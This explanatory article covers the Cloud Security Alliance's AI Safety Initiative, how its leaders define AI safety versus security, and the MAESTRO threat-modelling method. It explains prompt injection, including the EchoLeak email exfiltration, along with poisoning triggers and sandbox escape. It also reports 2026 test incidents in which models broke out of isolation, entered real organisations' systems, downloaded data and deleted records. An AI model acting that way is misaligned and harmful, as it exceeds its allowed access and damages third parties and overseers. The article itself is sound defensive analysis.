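# Jim Reavis, Caleb Sima and Ken Huang on AI Safety and AI Security at the Cloud Security Alliance

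## The initiative, its three leaders and the two meanings of safe AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on computer security, trains the people who apply it and runs a registry where companies can show that they follow it. It began with cloud computing, in which a business rents computing power and storage from a provider such as Amazon or Google instead of owning the machines. In 2023 it took up artificial intelligence and founded the AI Safety Initiative. The three men who have spoken most for this work are Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive; Caleb Sima, the initiative's chair; and Ken Huang, a consultant and author who co-chairs working groups.

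Reavis, Sima and Huang work in security, which is mostly about stopping attackers. "AI safety" usually means preventing an AI system from doing harm, whether or not anyone has attacked it. A company can be good at one and bad at the other, so it matters which one CSA has been working on under the name of safety.

### An industry body takes up AI

Reavis launched the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in 2009 at the RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry. Seventeen years later, CSA used the same conference to announce the CSAI Foundation, a separate non-profit that works only on AI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). CSA's members include cloud providers, AI companies, start-ups and the companies that buy from them. Volunteers do much of the research in working groups, and anyone can read the results for free. CSA published the first of these, a guide to cloud security,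 in 2009 and still updates it.

CSA sells online courses and certificate exams. In November 2026 it was advertising both at half price for Cyber Monday in a banner on its *Jim Reavis* profile page. One of its credentials, the Trusted AI Safety Expert, comes from a programme it developed with Northeastern University.

CSA is a non-profit, but it isn't a charity. ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance*, a summary of the organisation's US tax filings, lists it among business leagues and chambers of commerce, which exist to improve conditions for business. Donors can't deduct their gifts from tax. In 2023 CSA had revenue of $9.37 million and expenses of $8.51 million. That is small compared with the companies whose products it writes guidance about. None of this is unusual for an industry body, but it is relevant when AI companies help to draft the guidance.

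CSA's first AI publication was *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, which it brought to the 2023 RSA Conference as a release candidate, a nearly finished draft. (A Redmond Magazine article, *AI Safety Initiative Formed by the Cloud Security Alliance*, dates the paper to August, but CSA was already citing it in July, so August may be the date of the final version.) Much of the paper dealt with criminals who ask a chatbot how to scan a network for openings, word a fraudulent email, or write malicious code that keeps altering itself to get past defences. It also covered attacks on the chatbot itself.

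The paper was popular, and CSA decided to do more. On 20 July 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) named Sima chair of the AI Safety Initiative and asked him to develop its AI strategy and recommend guidance for "secure and responsible adoption of AI".

The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) formally launched the initiative on 12 December, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as corporate partners. Several of them build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, also joined. Four working groups had begun to meet, covering technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and organisational responsibilities. CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants, more than in any earlier initiative in its fourteen years, but didn't say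 how many were contributing written work.

The partners offered to help with drafting. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, said the company would contribute its expertise to guidelines for the wider industry, and Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, welcomed the chance to work on new security frameworks. No company committed in the announcement to changing how it built or tested its own models. CSA intended the guidelines for customers of any size who needed templates and know-how for using AI built by others. It concentrated at first on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but said it wanted its safeguards to help people prepare for much more powerful systems.

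The structure has since changed. By November 2026, the initiative's old web address led to CSAI Foundation's *Advancing the frontier of AI security & safety*, and the Cloud Security Alliance was inviting volunteers to join a single group, which it described in *AI Safety Working Group*. It is unclear whether the four original groups merged into that one.

Any corporate member can also help oversee CSA's AI activities by joining a council that works with an executive committee on strategy, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative Corporate Member Leadership Council*. A second council is meant to provide an outside view. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative Non-Profit Leadership Council* named two co-chairs in 2025, Mark Orsi of the Global Resilience Federation and Tima Soni of the United Nations' computing centre. Soni was also on CSA's own board by July 2026,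 according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Board and Executive Management*, so the council's leadership is not entirely external.

### Reavis, Sima and Huang

Reavis runs the whole organisation, including its AI work, and sits on its board. He earned a degree in business administration and computer science from Western Washington University in 1987 and has worked in security for more than thirty years as an entrepreneur, writer and speaker. When CSA announces a programme, he is usually the leader it quotes. His statements therefore carry the most institutional weight and are the most likely to also serve as promotion.

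Sima built security companies and then ran security for large ones. He co-founded SPI Dynamics, which HP bought, and Bluebox, which the mobile-security company Lookout bought. According to SC Media's *Caleb Sima*, he was also chief executive of Armorize, another security firm, held a senior post at the bank Capital One, and built a security team from nothing at Databricks, a data and machine-learning company. He then became chief security officer of Robinhood, the share-trading app. By his own account in Cloud Security Alliance's *Caleb Sima*, he was there while it grew from a valuation of $5.6 billion to a $40 billion stock-market listing. He had dropped out of high school, which he discussed with Chiodi in *The AI Episode* of the podcast *Cloud Security Today*. As chair of the initiative, he sets its direction. He has mostly talked about how AI changes the security job he already knows,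 as someone who has been responsible for a brokerage's security will tend to do.

Huang works more directly on the documents. He is a research fellow at CSA, and his biography there lists him as co-chair of the groups on controls and on organisational responsibilities, so he helps decide what safeguards a company should have and who inside the company should answer for them. He also earns his living from advising on this subject through DistributedApps.ai, a firm he runs that sells training and consulting on generative AI. CSA credits him with eight books on AI and Web3, a label for internet services that run on blockchains. According to SC Media's *Ken Huang*, he also teaches a graduate course on generative AI and data security at the University of San Francisco and co-chairs a project at OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

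Reavis is clearly still CSA's chief executive. CSA quoted him in that role in August 2026, and its website still listed him in it in late November. The evidence for Huang is almost as clear. In November he was listed as one of six co-chairs of the single AI Safety Working Group, though his biography on the same page still used the names of the older groups.

Sima's current role is harder to confirm. CSA listed him as chair of the AI Safety Initiative among its executive management in July 2026, and again on his profile in November. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Staff* did not include him in August, but a chair need not be an employee. A better reason for doubt is that CSA is slow to update its profiles. Cloud Security Alliance's *George Finney*, also from November, lists Finney, a security executive, at Southern Methodist University, while University of Texas System's *Chief Information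 Security Officer* lists him as head of security for the whole Texas system.

Sima probably remained chair of the initiative in late 2026, while Finney helped to lead an advisory body. ClearTech Loop's podcast episode *The CSA AI Safety Initiative with George Finney* introduces Finney as co-chair of CSA's "AI Safety Council", which could sound like Sima's job. But CSA has more than one council around the initiative, at least one of them with two co-chairs, and Palo Alto Networks' *George Finney* gave him a similar title, for a strategic advisory committee on AI safety, while he was still at his old university. It is unclear how much work was left for the initiative's chair once CSA had moved its AI work towards the new foundation.

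### Security, safety and the words around them

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their infrastructure from attack, theft and disruption. It shares the three aims of ordinary information security, known as the C.I.A. triad: confidentiality (only the right people can read information), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (systems work when people need them). For example, an attacker can damage a model's integrity by slipping false examples into its training data, or take away its availability by flooding the service with requests until it stops answering.

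AI safety is the prevention of harm that comes from what an AI system does, including when nobody has attacked it.

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant on its website. If a thief copied the model file, the large file of numbers that makes the assistant work, the company would lose something valuable and the thief could study it at leisure, but the assistant would go on answering customers as before. That would be a failure of security, specifically of confidentiality. Without any break-in, the assistant could also tell a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and the customer could end up in hospital. By the measure of the triad, nothing would have failed, because the file would still be secret, nobody would have tampered with it, and the website would be up.

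Many cases are harder to classify. In an attack called prompt injection, someone might hide text in a web page that the assistant reads, so that the assistant treats the text as an instruction and gives out the wrong dose. This is a security failure that causes a safety failure. A criminal might also ask a chatbot that nobody has attacked to write a fraudulent email. The harm comes from what the system does, so it belongs to safety, but the victim's IT department will still classify it as security, as CSA did in its ChatGPT paper.

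Alignment is the part of safety concerned with making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. If the pharmacy loaded an out-of-date table of doses, its assistant may be doing what its makers wanted, but with bad information. If the assistant learned in training to agree with whatever the customer proposes, because customers rated agreeable answers highly, it has an alignment problem, since the fault is in the goal it learned.

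A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation puts in place and an auditor can check, such as encrypting the model file or keeping a record of everyone who opens it. Security teams work out which controls they need through threat modelling, in which they systematically list what could go wrong in a system, how serious it would be and what would prevent it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. If the pharmacy's assistant becomes an agent, the list gets longer, because the assistant could order the wrong drug as well as recommend it.

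The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is CSA's catalogue of controls for organisations that build or use AI. *AI Controls Matrix* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) listed 243 control objectives, which are statements of what a safeguard must achieve, and *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) listed 247 in 18 subject areas. STAR is CSA's public registry, where companies file either their own answers to a security questionnaire or a certification from an outside auditor. CSA opened the certification level to AI services in November 2025.

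CSA uses "safety" and "security" much more loosely than this. When it appointed Sima, Reavis looked forward to creating "the prescription for securing AI". In the same announcement, Sima said that "in the cybersecurity industry, our priority is safety" and spoke of fitting AI to "our existing safety principles", by which a security executive presumably means security principles. At the launch, Knight of OpenAI hoped for standards that would make AI systems "secure". SC Media and *Caleb Sima*, a speaker page for the 2024 Black Hat conference, both call him chair of the "AI Security Initiative" instead of the AI Safety Initiative. CSA has told companies that STAR can validate their "AI safety and governance practices" and has also marketed it under the title *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

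The documents also lean towards security. Bregkou, a CSA analyst, describes a Model Security section of the AICM with 13 controls, and the threats she lists for it include poisoned models, prompt injection and theft of the model file. In November 2026, the AI Safety Working Group's three latest publications were about using AI to test computer systems for weaknesses, organising a security department, and handling software flaws, and their titles suggest little about problems like the painkiller advice.

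CSA may still have meant more by "safety" than security. The same working group lists ethics and societal impact in its scope, and at the launch CSA spoke of deploying AI in a "safe, ethical, and compliant manner", which covers much more than keeping intruders out. Security people might also reasonably think that their methods, listing threats and checking controls, would work on harmful behaviour too. In that case, the loose wording reflects a claim about how to make AI safe, which could turn out to be right or wrong.

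## Caleb Sima on why most of securing AI is ordinary security

In December 2023, the month CSA launched the AI Safety Initiative, Sima described his plans for it to the trade publication Pure AI. He said other people were already working on job losses and on whether AI might take over, so the initiative would work on how companies can deploy AI safely in practice.

Sima thought companies already knew how to do most of what securing AI requires. He estimated that "AI security" is about 5 percent of the work and existing controls are the other 95 percent. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) appointed him that July, he had spoken of finding out "where we need to innovate", and his estimate five months later implied that little of the work needed innovation.

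Sima's view implies that a company that wants to use AI should start with the security team it has and be suspicious of anyone selling a whole new kind of protection. If he is wrong, the company could pass its audits and still run an assistant that a stranger can trick into giving away its files.

### The model as a file

Sima gave the example of a model that a company keeps as a file in cloud storage. Someone has to decide who may open, copy or replace the file, and security teams have been making such decisions about payroll spreadsheets for decades. The only task he considered specific to AI in this example was checking whether anyone had tampered with the model.

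Even that check is partly ordinary, because a company can detect changes to a model the same way it detects changes to a spreadsheet. A program computes a hash, a short string of characters that works as a file's fingerprint. If an intruder changes a single number in the model, the hash no longer matches the one the company recorded.

A fingerprint doesn't help if the attacker tampered with the model before the fingerprint was taken. Someone who slips false examples into the training data can train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The company then fingerprints a model that is already compromised, and later checks will still match. To find the fault, the company has to test how the model behaves, and it can't try every phrase. So the AI-specific task in Sima's example is one item on a list, but it may be the hardest to finish.

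He also argued that data leakage is a matter of trusting the company that holds the model. If an employee pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot, the employer wants to know whether the provider will keep the text, train on it or let its staff read it. Any business that stores its email with an outside provider has already asked most of these questions, and it can get answers the same way, by reading the terms and asking for an audit report. Sima's argument seems mostly right for a chatbot that only answers the person typing.

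### Counting the controls

Sima's 95/5 split is a rule of thumb, with no data behind it. CSA's AI Controls Matrix offers one way to test it.

Every control in the matrix has a label. In *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, Catteddu (2025), CSA's chief technology officer, listed three types: specific to AI, related to both AI and cloud computing, and specific to cloud computing. *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a walkthrough of the spreadsheet by the outside newsletter Resilient Cyber, also mentions some controls marked as cloud and AI and others marked strictly as AI. Neither Catteddu's announcement nor Bregkou's for the current version gives a total for each label.

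According to Bregkou, the current AI matrix contains everything in CSA's older catalogue for cloud computing. Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) lists 207 controls in that older catalogue. The AI matrix has 247, so CSA added roughly 40 for AI, or about 16 percent of the AI matrix.

The 13 Model Security controls alone make up just over 5 percent of the catalogue, close to Sima's estimate, but CSA put other AI controls elsewhere, including one on sandboxing (running an AI system in a sealed-off environment), one on the boundaries of agents and one against prompt injection. Sixteen percent is the fairer number. That is three times Sima's estimate, though more than four-fifths of the catalogue still consists of controls that CSA had already written for the cloud.

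There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the count. CSA built the AI matrix on top of the cloud one, so most of the controls would have been ordinary ones whatever AI needed. The count also depends on how finely CSA divided each subject. Encryption has 21 controls, including separate ones for activating, suspending and deactivating a key, and data centre security has 15, including one for cabling. Agent boundaries have only one control, though a company could easily spend more time on it than on all its cabling.

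Some of the ordinary controls also involve new work. One requires a company to have an independent assessment at least once a year, which would fit in an older security standard. But Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises AI providers to meet it with assessors who have AI expertise and, where applicable, with adversarial testing, in which the assessors attack the system to see how it fails. The company might need to hire a kind of specialist it has never needed before, even though an auditor would count this as one ordinary control.

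Another method is to ask how much of each control an ordinary standard already covers. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares the first version of the matrix with a general security catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. It rates 37 controls as fully covered, 161 as substantially covered and 45 as partly or weakly covered, with an average of 74 percent. By this measure, about a quarter of the content is new. But the comparison is careless in places. Its explanation for the control on checking a model's output is about detecting changes to the model file, which is a different problem.

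AIUC-1, a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, is better evidence for Sima because its designers started with agents and had no cloud catalogue to carry over. When Bregkou's colleagues compared it with CSA's matrix, they found that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of CSA's controls, or 39 percent, to older standards. These controls cover subjects such as physical security, staff and laptops. AIUC-1's designers still assumed that a company would need a good deal of ordinary security underneath.

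All of these are counts of items on a list. A company can use them to estimate how many new things an auditor will ask about, but not how many hours each will take or which will stop the attacks it actually faces. Sima didn't say whether his 5 percent was meant to measure items, hours of work or attacks stopped.

### When the model acts

In the same interview, Sima forecast that models would soon make decisions and take actions themselves. He gave the example of an assistant that can both read a person's email and post publicly. By 2026 he was using a similar agent.

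This changes the security problem, because an assistant with access to an inbox is more like a user with its own permissions than like a stored model that has to be protected from users. Anyone who knows the inbox's address can also send it text.

Suppose a stranger tries prompt injection by sending an email with a hidden line that asks the assistant to publish the finance director's latest message. The employee is allowed to read that message and post on the company's account, so the assistant is too. If the injection works, every permission check will still have given the correct result.

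Researchers have shown that something close to this can happen in a real product. Hive Security describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in June 2025. The attacker needed no stolen password or malicious program, only an email with hidden instructions, which the victim never had to open. When Copilot summarised the mailbox, it read the instructions and sent files from the victim's Microsoft accounts to the attacker.

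EchoLeak is also a problem for Sima's argument about data leakage. The customer could have been right to trust Microsoft with its files, since the leak came from a third party who had access only to the victim's email address. Trust in the provider still matters, but it is not enough once the model can send data somewhere.

Ordinary security still has an answer, which is to give the assistant fewer permissions. One version is Meta's "Agent Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Sima's email assistant would have all three. In an April 2026 episode of the AI Security Podcast, which Sima hosts with Ashish Rajan, Google researcher Elie Bursztein told Rajan that the order of actions also matters, and that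 an agent should never look at private banking data and then browse the open internet.

Practical advice from 2026 is much like what Sima would have predicted. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, discussed a case in which Anthropic's Claude detected that an attacker had compromised the computer it was working on. An automatic filter, designed specially for AI and meant to approve safe commands, had let the malicious program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. Willison recommended running such agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach, all measures that would have been familiar to a system administrator in 2005.

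The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose list of 18 basic controls many security teams use, reached a similar conclusion. It extended its existing controls to agents without asking anyone to adopt a new framework, according to TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access*.

But these controls work by taking away what made the agent useful. A company that wants an assistant to read incoming email and reply to customers can't solve its problem by forbidding either task. It could ask an employee to approve each reply, but after hundreds of replies the employee will probably stop reading them. The company needs a model that reliably distinguishes instructions from text it should only read, and access permissions can't provide that. According to Sysdig, a security vendor, OpenAI describes prompt injection as a frontier problem that it is still working on.

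Familiar controls also sometimes need changing to suit AI agents. Igor Andriushchenko, head of security at the software company Lovable, told Rajan in April 2026 that he keeps agents away from sensitive passwords with the same tools he would use for human developers. But he recommended listing what an agent may not do, whereas security teams usually list what a program may do and forbid the rest. Google appears to want to separate agents more clearly from traditional software. In late November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Security & scams* carried a report that Google will require agents to use a special protocol for Gmail from February, and will end their access through the channel that traditional software uses.

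The 95/5 split is still a fair description of a company's to-do list, where most items are old, but it describes the risk poorly, because an agent can do serious damage through the small part that is new.

### Sima's later view

Sima seems to agree about where the danger is. Snyder interviewed him in *Caleb Sima of WhiteRabbit*, an episode of the podcast *Modern Cyber*. It appears to date from 2025 or later, because it discusses "vibe coding", a term from that year for letting AI write software from a plain description. Sima ranked prompt injection as the most likely and most damaging threat to AI systems, with data poisoning close behind. Both belong to the 5 percent. This ranking is consistent with his old estimate, since a small share of the work can account for a large share of the risk, but a company that heard only the estimate would set the wrong priorities.

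The other worry he raised with Snyder is that employees in departments such as HR and finance can now build their own applications with AI, and the security team may not know that these exist. TechInformed cites a CSA study in which 54 percent of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 31 percent had formally adopted a policy for governing agents. Companies needed to know what software they were running before chatbots existed, so this supports Sima's view that much of the work is ordinary, though it also suggests that many companies haven't done that work.

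Sima still uses agents himself. In a February 2026 episode of his podcast, which Audible lists as *How to Build Your Own AI Chief of Staff with Claude Code*, he showed Rajan "Pepper", an agent he had built to manage his email, schedule his meetings and bring in other AI agents when needed. Pepper is fairly close to the assistant he described in 2023, though the episode's summary doesn't mention public posting.

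The AI Security Podcast's other episodes from 2026 mix old remedies with talk of large changes. In April, he and Rajan discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Sima argued that this was more than hype. The advice from the conversation was to patch within hours instead of a month, assume that intruders are already inside, and set decoys to catch them. Security teams had been doing all of these things for years, only more slowly. But another of their episodes is called *Why AI Agents Are Forcing a Redesign of Application Security?*, which suggests that AI changes more than 5 percent of the work.

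Sima advises and invests in security start-ups, according to his Cloud Security Alliance profile. Fundable's *WhiteRabbit Ventures*, an entry in an investor database, describes WhiteRabbit as a studio founded in 2024 to help create cybersecurity companies, and lists two investments, Spectrum Security and Helmet Security. The 95/5 estimate gives customers a reason not to buy new AI security products. That goes against his business interests, which makes the estimate a little more credible. The Mythos episode also covered why 60 percent of older security vendors might not survive. This claim deserves more suspicion, because their failure would benefit an investor in new vendors.

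The sharpest challenge to Sima's view on his own podcast came from Sounil Yu, a co-founder of the security company Knostic. Sima and Rajan interviewed him in May 2026 about OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. The episode's summary calls prompt injection a "red herring" compared with the danger that an agent might delete the user's hard drive to complete a badly defined task. It also warns that agents will keep trying to escape their sandboxes.

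Sima and Yu are worried about different things. Prompt injection needs an attacker, so Sima is ranking security threats. No attacker is involved when Yu's agent wipes the drive, so that is a safety failure. Ordinary controls such as a backup and a sandbox would limit the damage, but neither would make the agent understand that its owner wanted to keep the files. Sima's estimate has no obvious place for that problem, which is closer to the ones he left to other people in 2023.

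## Ken Huang on defining the two fields and modelling threats to AI agents

Sima had left it to others to deal with harm that involves no attacker. Huang tried to define this kind of harm in March 2024, three months after Sima described those plans. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Huang (2024) explained that discussions in the initiative's working groups had convinced him people needed the difference spelled out. Less than a year later he published MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to AI agents. Huang takes safety at least as seriously as security in the essay, but MAESTRO is almost entirely about security.

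### The 2024 essay

Huang defines AI security as the C.I.A. triad applied to an AI system's data, models and outputs. Confidentiality includes keeping training data private, preventing theft of the model, and stopping the model from revealing secrets in its answers. Integrity covers the model, its data and its answers. He counts having enough specialised chips as part of availability, so a company that can't buy enough of them has a security problem by his definition.

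Huang found safety harder to define. He wrote that the field had no common definitions, so he first went through twelve debated topics, from self-driving car accidents to military AI and calls for a pause in research. He then grouped the concerns into five parts: alignment with human values, reliability, transparency, fairness and privacy. He called alignment the crux of the problem and doubted that anyone could solve it perfectly, because people disagree about ethics. Among other things, he suggested that communities might use blockchains to develop shared values for AI. Even if that worked, a blockchain wouldn't help developers get a model to follow those values.

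He also compared the two fields in five respects:

| | AI security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Protecting systems, data and infrastructure from attack | Preventing unintended harm from a system's behaviour |
| Risks | Data breaches, model theft, adversarial attacks | Bias, opaque decisions, harm to people and society |
| Ethics | Present, but secondary to technical protection | Central |
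| Techniques | Encryption, secure hardware, adversarial training | Value learning, explainable AI, audits of algorithms |
| Stakeholders | Security experts, regulators, industry partners | Ethicists, policymakers, affected communities |

The row on scope would be enough to classify most cases. The other rows mostly describe who currently works on each problem and with what tools, which could change without changing the boundary between the two fields.

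Huang wrote that the initiative's "initial focus" was security and its long-term objective was to cover both safety and security, but he gave no date for the change. More than two and a half years later, the working group's latest publications were still on security, though CSA has since taken up severe harms in its Catastrophic Risk Annex.

### Testing the boundary

Huang counts privacy as part of security, under confidentiality, and also as one of the five parts of safety. One could defend this, since a thief can violate people's privacy and so can a company that trains a model on records it had no right to use. But he recommends many of the same tools for both, including homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it) and differential privacy (adding random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's record from the results), so a company reading the essay couldn't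 tell which of its teams should do the work.

The same happens with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it so that it learns to resist them. Huang first recommends it to protect a model's integrity and later to make safe systems reliable. He then lists it only under security when he compares techniques.

Huang's choice of new approaches to safety is harder to defend. One is JEPA, a family of models from Meta that learn an internal picture of the world from images and video. Huang argues that JEPA's better grasp of data helps it spot malicious patterns and that its efficiency leaves room for security measures. But these would be security benefits rather than safety benefits, and almost any capable and efficient model would offer them.

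Another is the Forward-Forward algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton's alternative to the usual way of training a neural network. Developers normally run data forward through the network, measure the error, and send corrections backward through every layer. Hinton's version uses two forward passes instead, one with real data and one with false examples, and each layer learns to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. A developer could use the algorithm to train a model towards a bad goal as easily as a good one.

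Huang's third example, mechanistic interpretability, does belong on the list. Researchers in that field try to work out how a model reaches its decisions, which might let them find a bad goal before it causes harm.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) made a simpler distinction a year later under the same title, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. For them, safety is about unintentional harm and security is about intentional attack. They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line might garble it, Alice can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the text, which Bob recalculates to detect changes. An eavesdropper could do the same damage on purpose and calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against her.

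This is a better test than Huang's five comparisons because it gives a reason for separating the two fields. It also explains some of the overlap in his lists. Lin and colleagues point out that methods for making models more robust can improve both safety and security, but aggressive adversarial training may make a model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. A company that uses such training to improve security could therefore make its product less safe.

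Their distinction is less clear for misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for malicious code and the chatbot provides it. Lin and colleagues count this as a security problem because the criminal means harm. But their formal definition of security covers attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations, and the criminal attacked none of these by asking for code. The case doesn't clearly fit Huang's comparison either, because the harm is intended but the system is intact.

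The International AI Safety Report, an assessment written by scientists with UK government support, would call a request for malicious code a safety matter, though another scheme calls it a security matter. In the 2025 edition, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", while security means resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks. Readers therefore can't tell what a company's investment in "AI safety" covers without knowing which scheme the company uses.

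### The incidents of summer 2026

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, and they turn off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models can do. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models in such tests had reached other organisations' real systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

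Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported unauthorised access to three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and it gained access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

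For the affected organisations, these were familiar security failures. Someone had accessed their data without permission, and in one case had deleted some of it. OpenAI also had its own security failure, because its models defeated its controls. Anthropic's models didn't have to defeat any controls, because a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

All of them were safety failures too, because the harm came from what the AI systems did and nobody had attacked them. They also count as safety failures under Huang's definition. Lin's test is harder to apply, because the companies didn't intend a break-in but the models were certainly trying to break in. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, so they would probably also call these safety failures, though they would have to describe a deliberate intrusion as unintentional harm.

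Anthropic changed its view on whether the models were also misaligned. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, the harness being the software around the model. The models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both operational security and two alignment problems.

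The September assessment explained why. Anthropic had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record of the incident and given it stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI likewise called its models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

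Another case is closer to a safety failure alone. OpenAI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol then used real outside accounts and services in ways the institute had not authorised. No barrier had failed, though the institute thought it might have contributed to this by not telling the models how they were allowed to use the internet.

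How a company classifies these incidents affects what it fixes. A company that treated them only as security failures could have sealed its test environments and left the models unchanged. Both companies tightened isolation and monitoring, but they also put more work into alignment.

### MAESTRO and the older methods

Security teams had several ways of modelling threats before AI agents existed. Microsoft's STRIDE, probably the best known, sorts threats into six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, reviewed STRIDE and five other methods and judged that all six needed additions to work for agents.

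His replacement, MAESTRO, stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers:

1. Foundation models: the AI model at the core of the agent.
2. Data operations: the databases and documents the agent draws on.
3. Agent frameworks: the toolkits developers use to build it.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the machines and cloud services it runs on.
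5. Evaluation and observability: the tools for testing and monitoring it.
6. Security and compliance: protections that cut across all the other layers, including AI agents that do security work.
7. Agent ecosystem: the marketplace and business applications where agents meet users and one another.

Huang lists 50 threats under these layers and five more that cross layers. A team applies the method in six steps. Suppose the pharmacy chain has turned its assistant into an agent that can order drugs. The team would first break the system into parts and assign each part to a layer, with the model in layer 1 and the table of doses in layer 2. Second, it would review the threats listed for each layer and adapt them to its own system, noting for example that someone might corrupt the dose table. Third, it would look for attacks that cross layers. An intruder who got into the server in layer 4 could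 change the dose table in layer 2, and the agent would order the wrong drug in layer 7.

In the fourth step the team estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and ranks them. It then plans defences for the worst ones. Finally it puts the defences in place, watches for new threats and updates the analysis as the system changes.

A good analyst could find the corrupted dose table with STRIDE, under tampering. But MAESTRO has entries for two threats that nothing in STRIDE's six categories would bring to mind: copying a model by sending it many questions, and feeding false data to the monitoring tools to hide an attack.

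Many of MAESTRO's other entries are STRIDE categories applied in new places. Denial of service appears in four of the seven layers, agent impersonation is a form of spoofing, and repudiation appears under the same name. STRIDE's categories also seem to cover most new threats. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) uses a list of 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, each with a STRIDE category. *ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps STRIDE and adds one category for attacks specific to AI agents, a smaller change than Huang's. MAESTRO's main advantage is that it shows people where to look, which probably helps most when a team knows security well but knows little about AI.

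### OpenClaw as a worked example

In *OpenClaw Threat Model*, Huang (2026) applied the method to OpenClaw, the free agent program that Yu had warned could wipe a user's drive. OpenClaw can run commands on its owner's computer and take instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp. Huang found 34 threats in the first six layers alone and rated each from low to critical.

In the model layer, Huang was most worried about prompt injection through chat messages and about credentials for the model provider. OpenClaw's defences against injection include cleaning incoming text and periodically condensing long conversations, which gives an attacker less time to deceive the agent gradually. In the data layer, he found passwords and access tokens in unencrypted files, and add-ons that run with all of the agent's permissions. A scanner checks the add-ons for dangerous commands. In the framework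 layer, an attacker might trick the agent into misusing its tools. OpenClaw defends against this with lists of permitted tools, human approval for sensitive commands and a sandbox.

The infrastructure threats mostly involved owners accidentally opening the agent's controls to the internet. By default, the agent accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. In the security layer, the main danger was letting any stranger message the agent. The default defence is a code that the owner has to approve. There are about 500 billion possible codes and each expires after an hour, so guessing one is unlikely to work. In the ecosystem layer, Huang warned of malicious plug-ins, because OpenClaw didn't require a verified signature before installing them.

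Much of this would be familiar to someone who had never worked on AI, which fits Sima's estimate that 95 percent of the work is ordinary. The analysis would be a useful checklist for an owner, but it needs careful reading because, under "mitigation", Huang mixes protections OpenClaw already had with ones it ought to have, such as signed add-ons.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. SecuraAI's *Threat Modeling an Agentic AI Platform with MAESTRO + OWASP ASI* (2026), a small project from the same month, used MAESTRO and a second checklist to examine OpenClaw and listed ten threats. It may have grouped them more broadly, but a company comparing the two reports would struggle to tell whether one had missed something.

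### Misaligned goals

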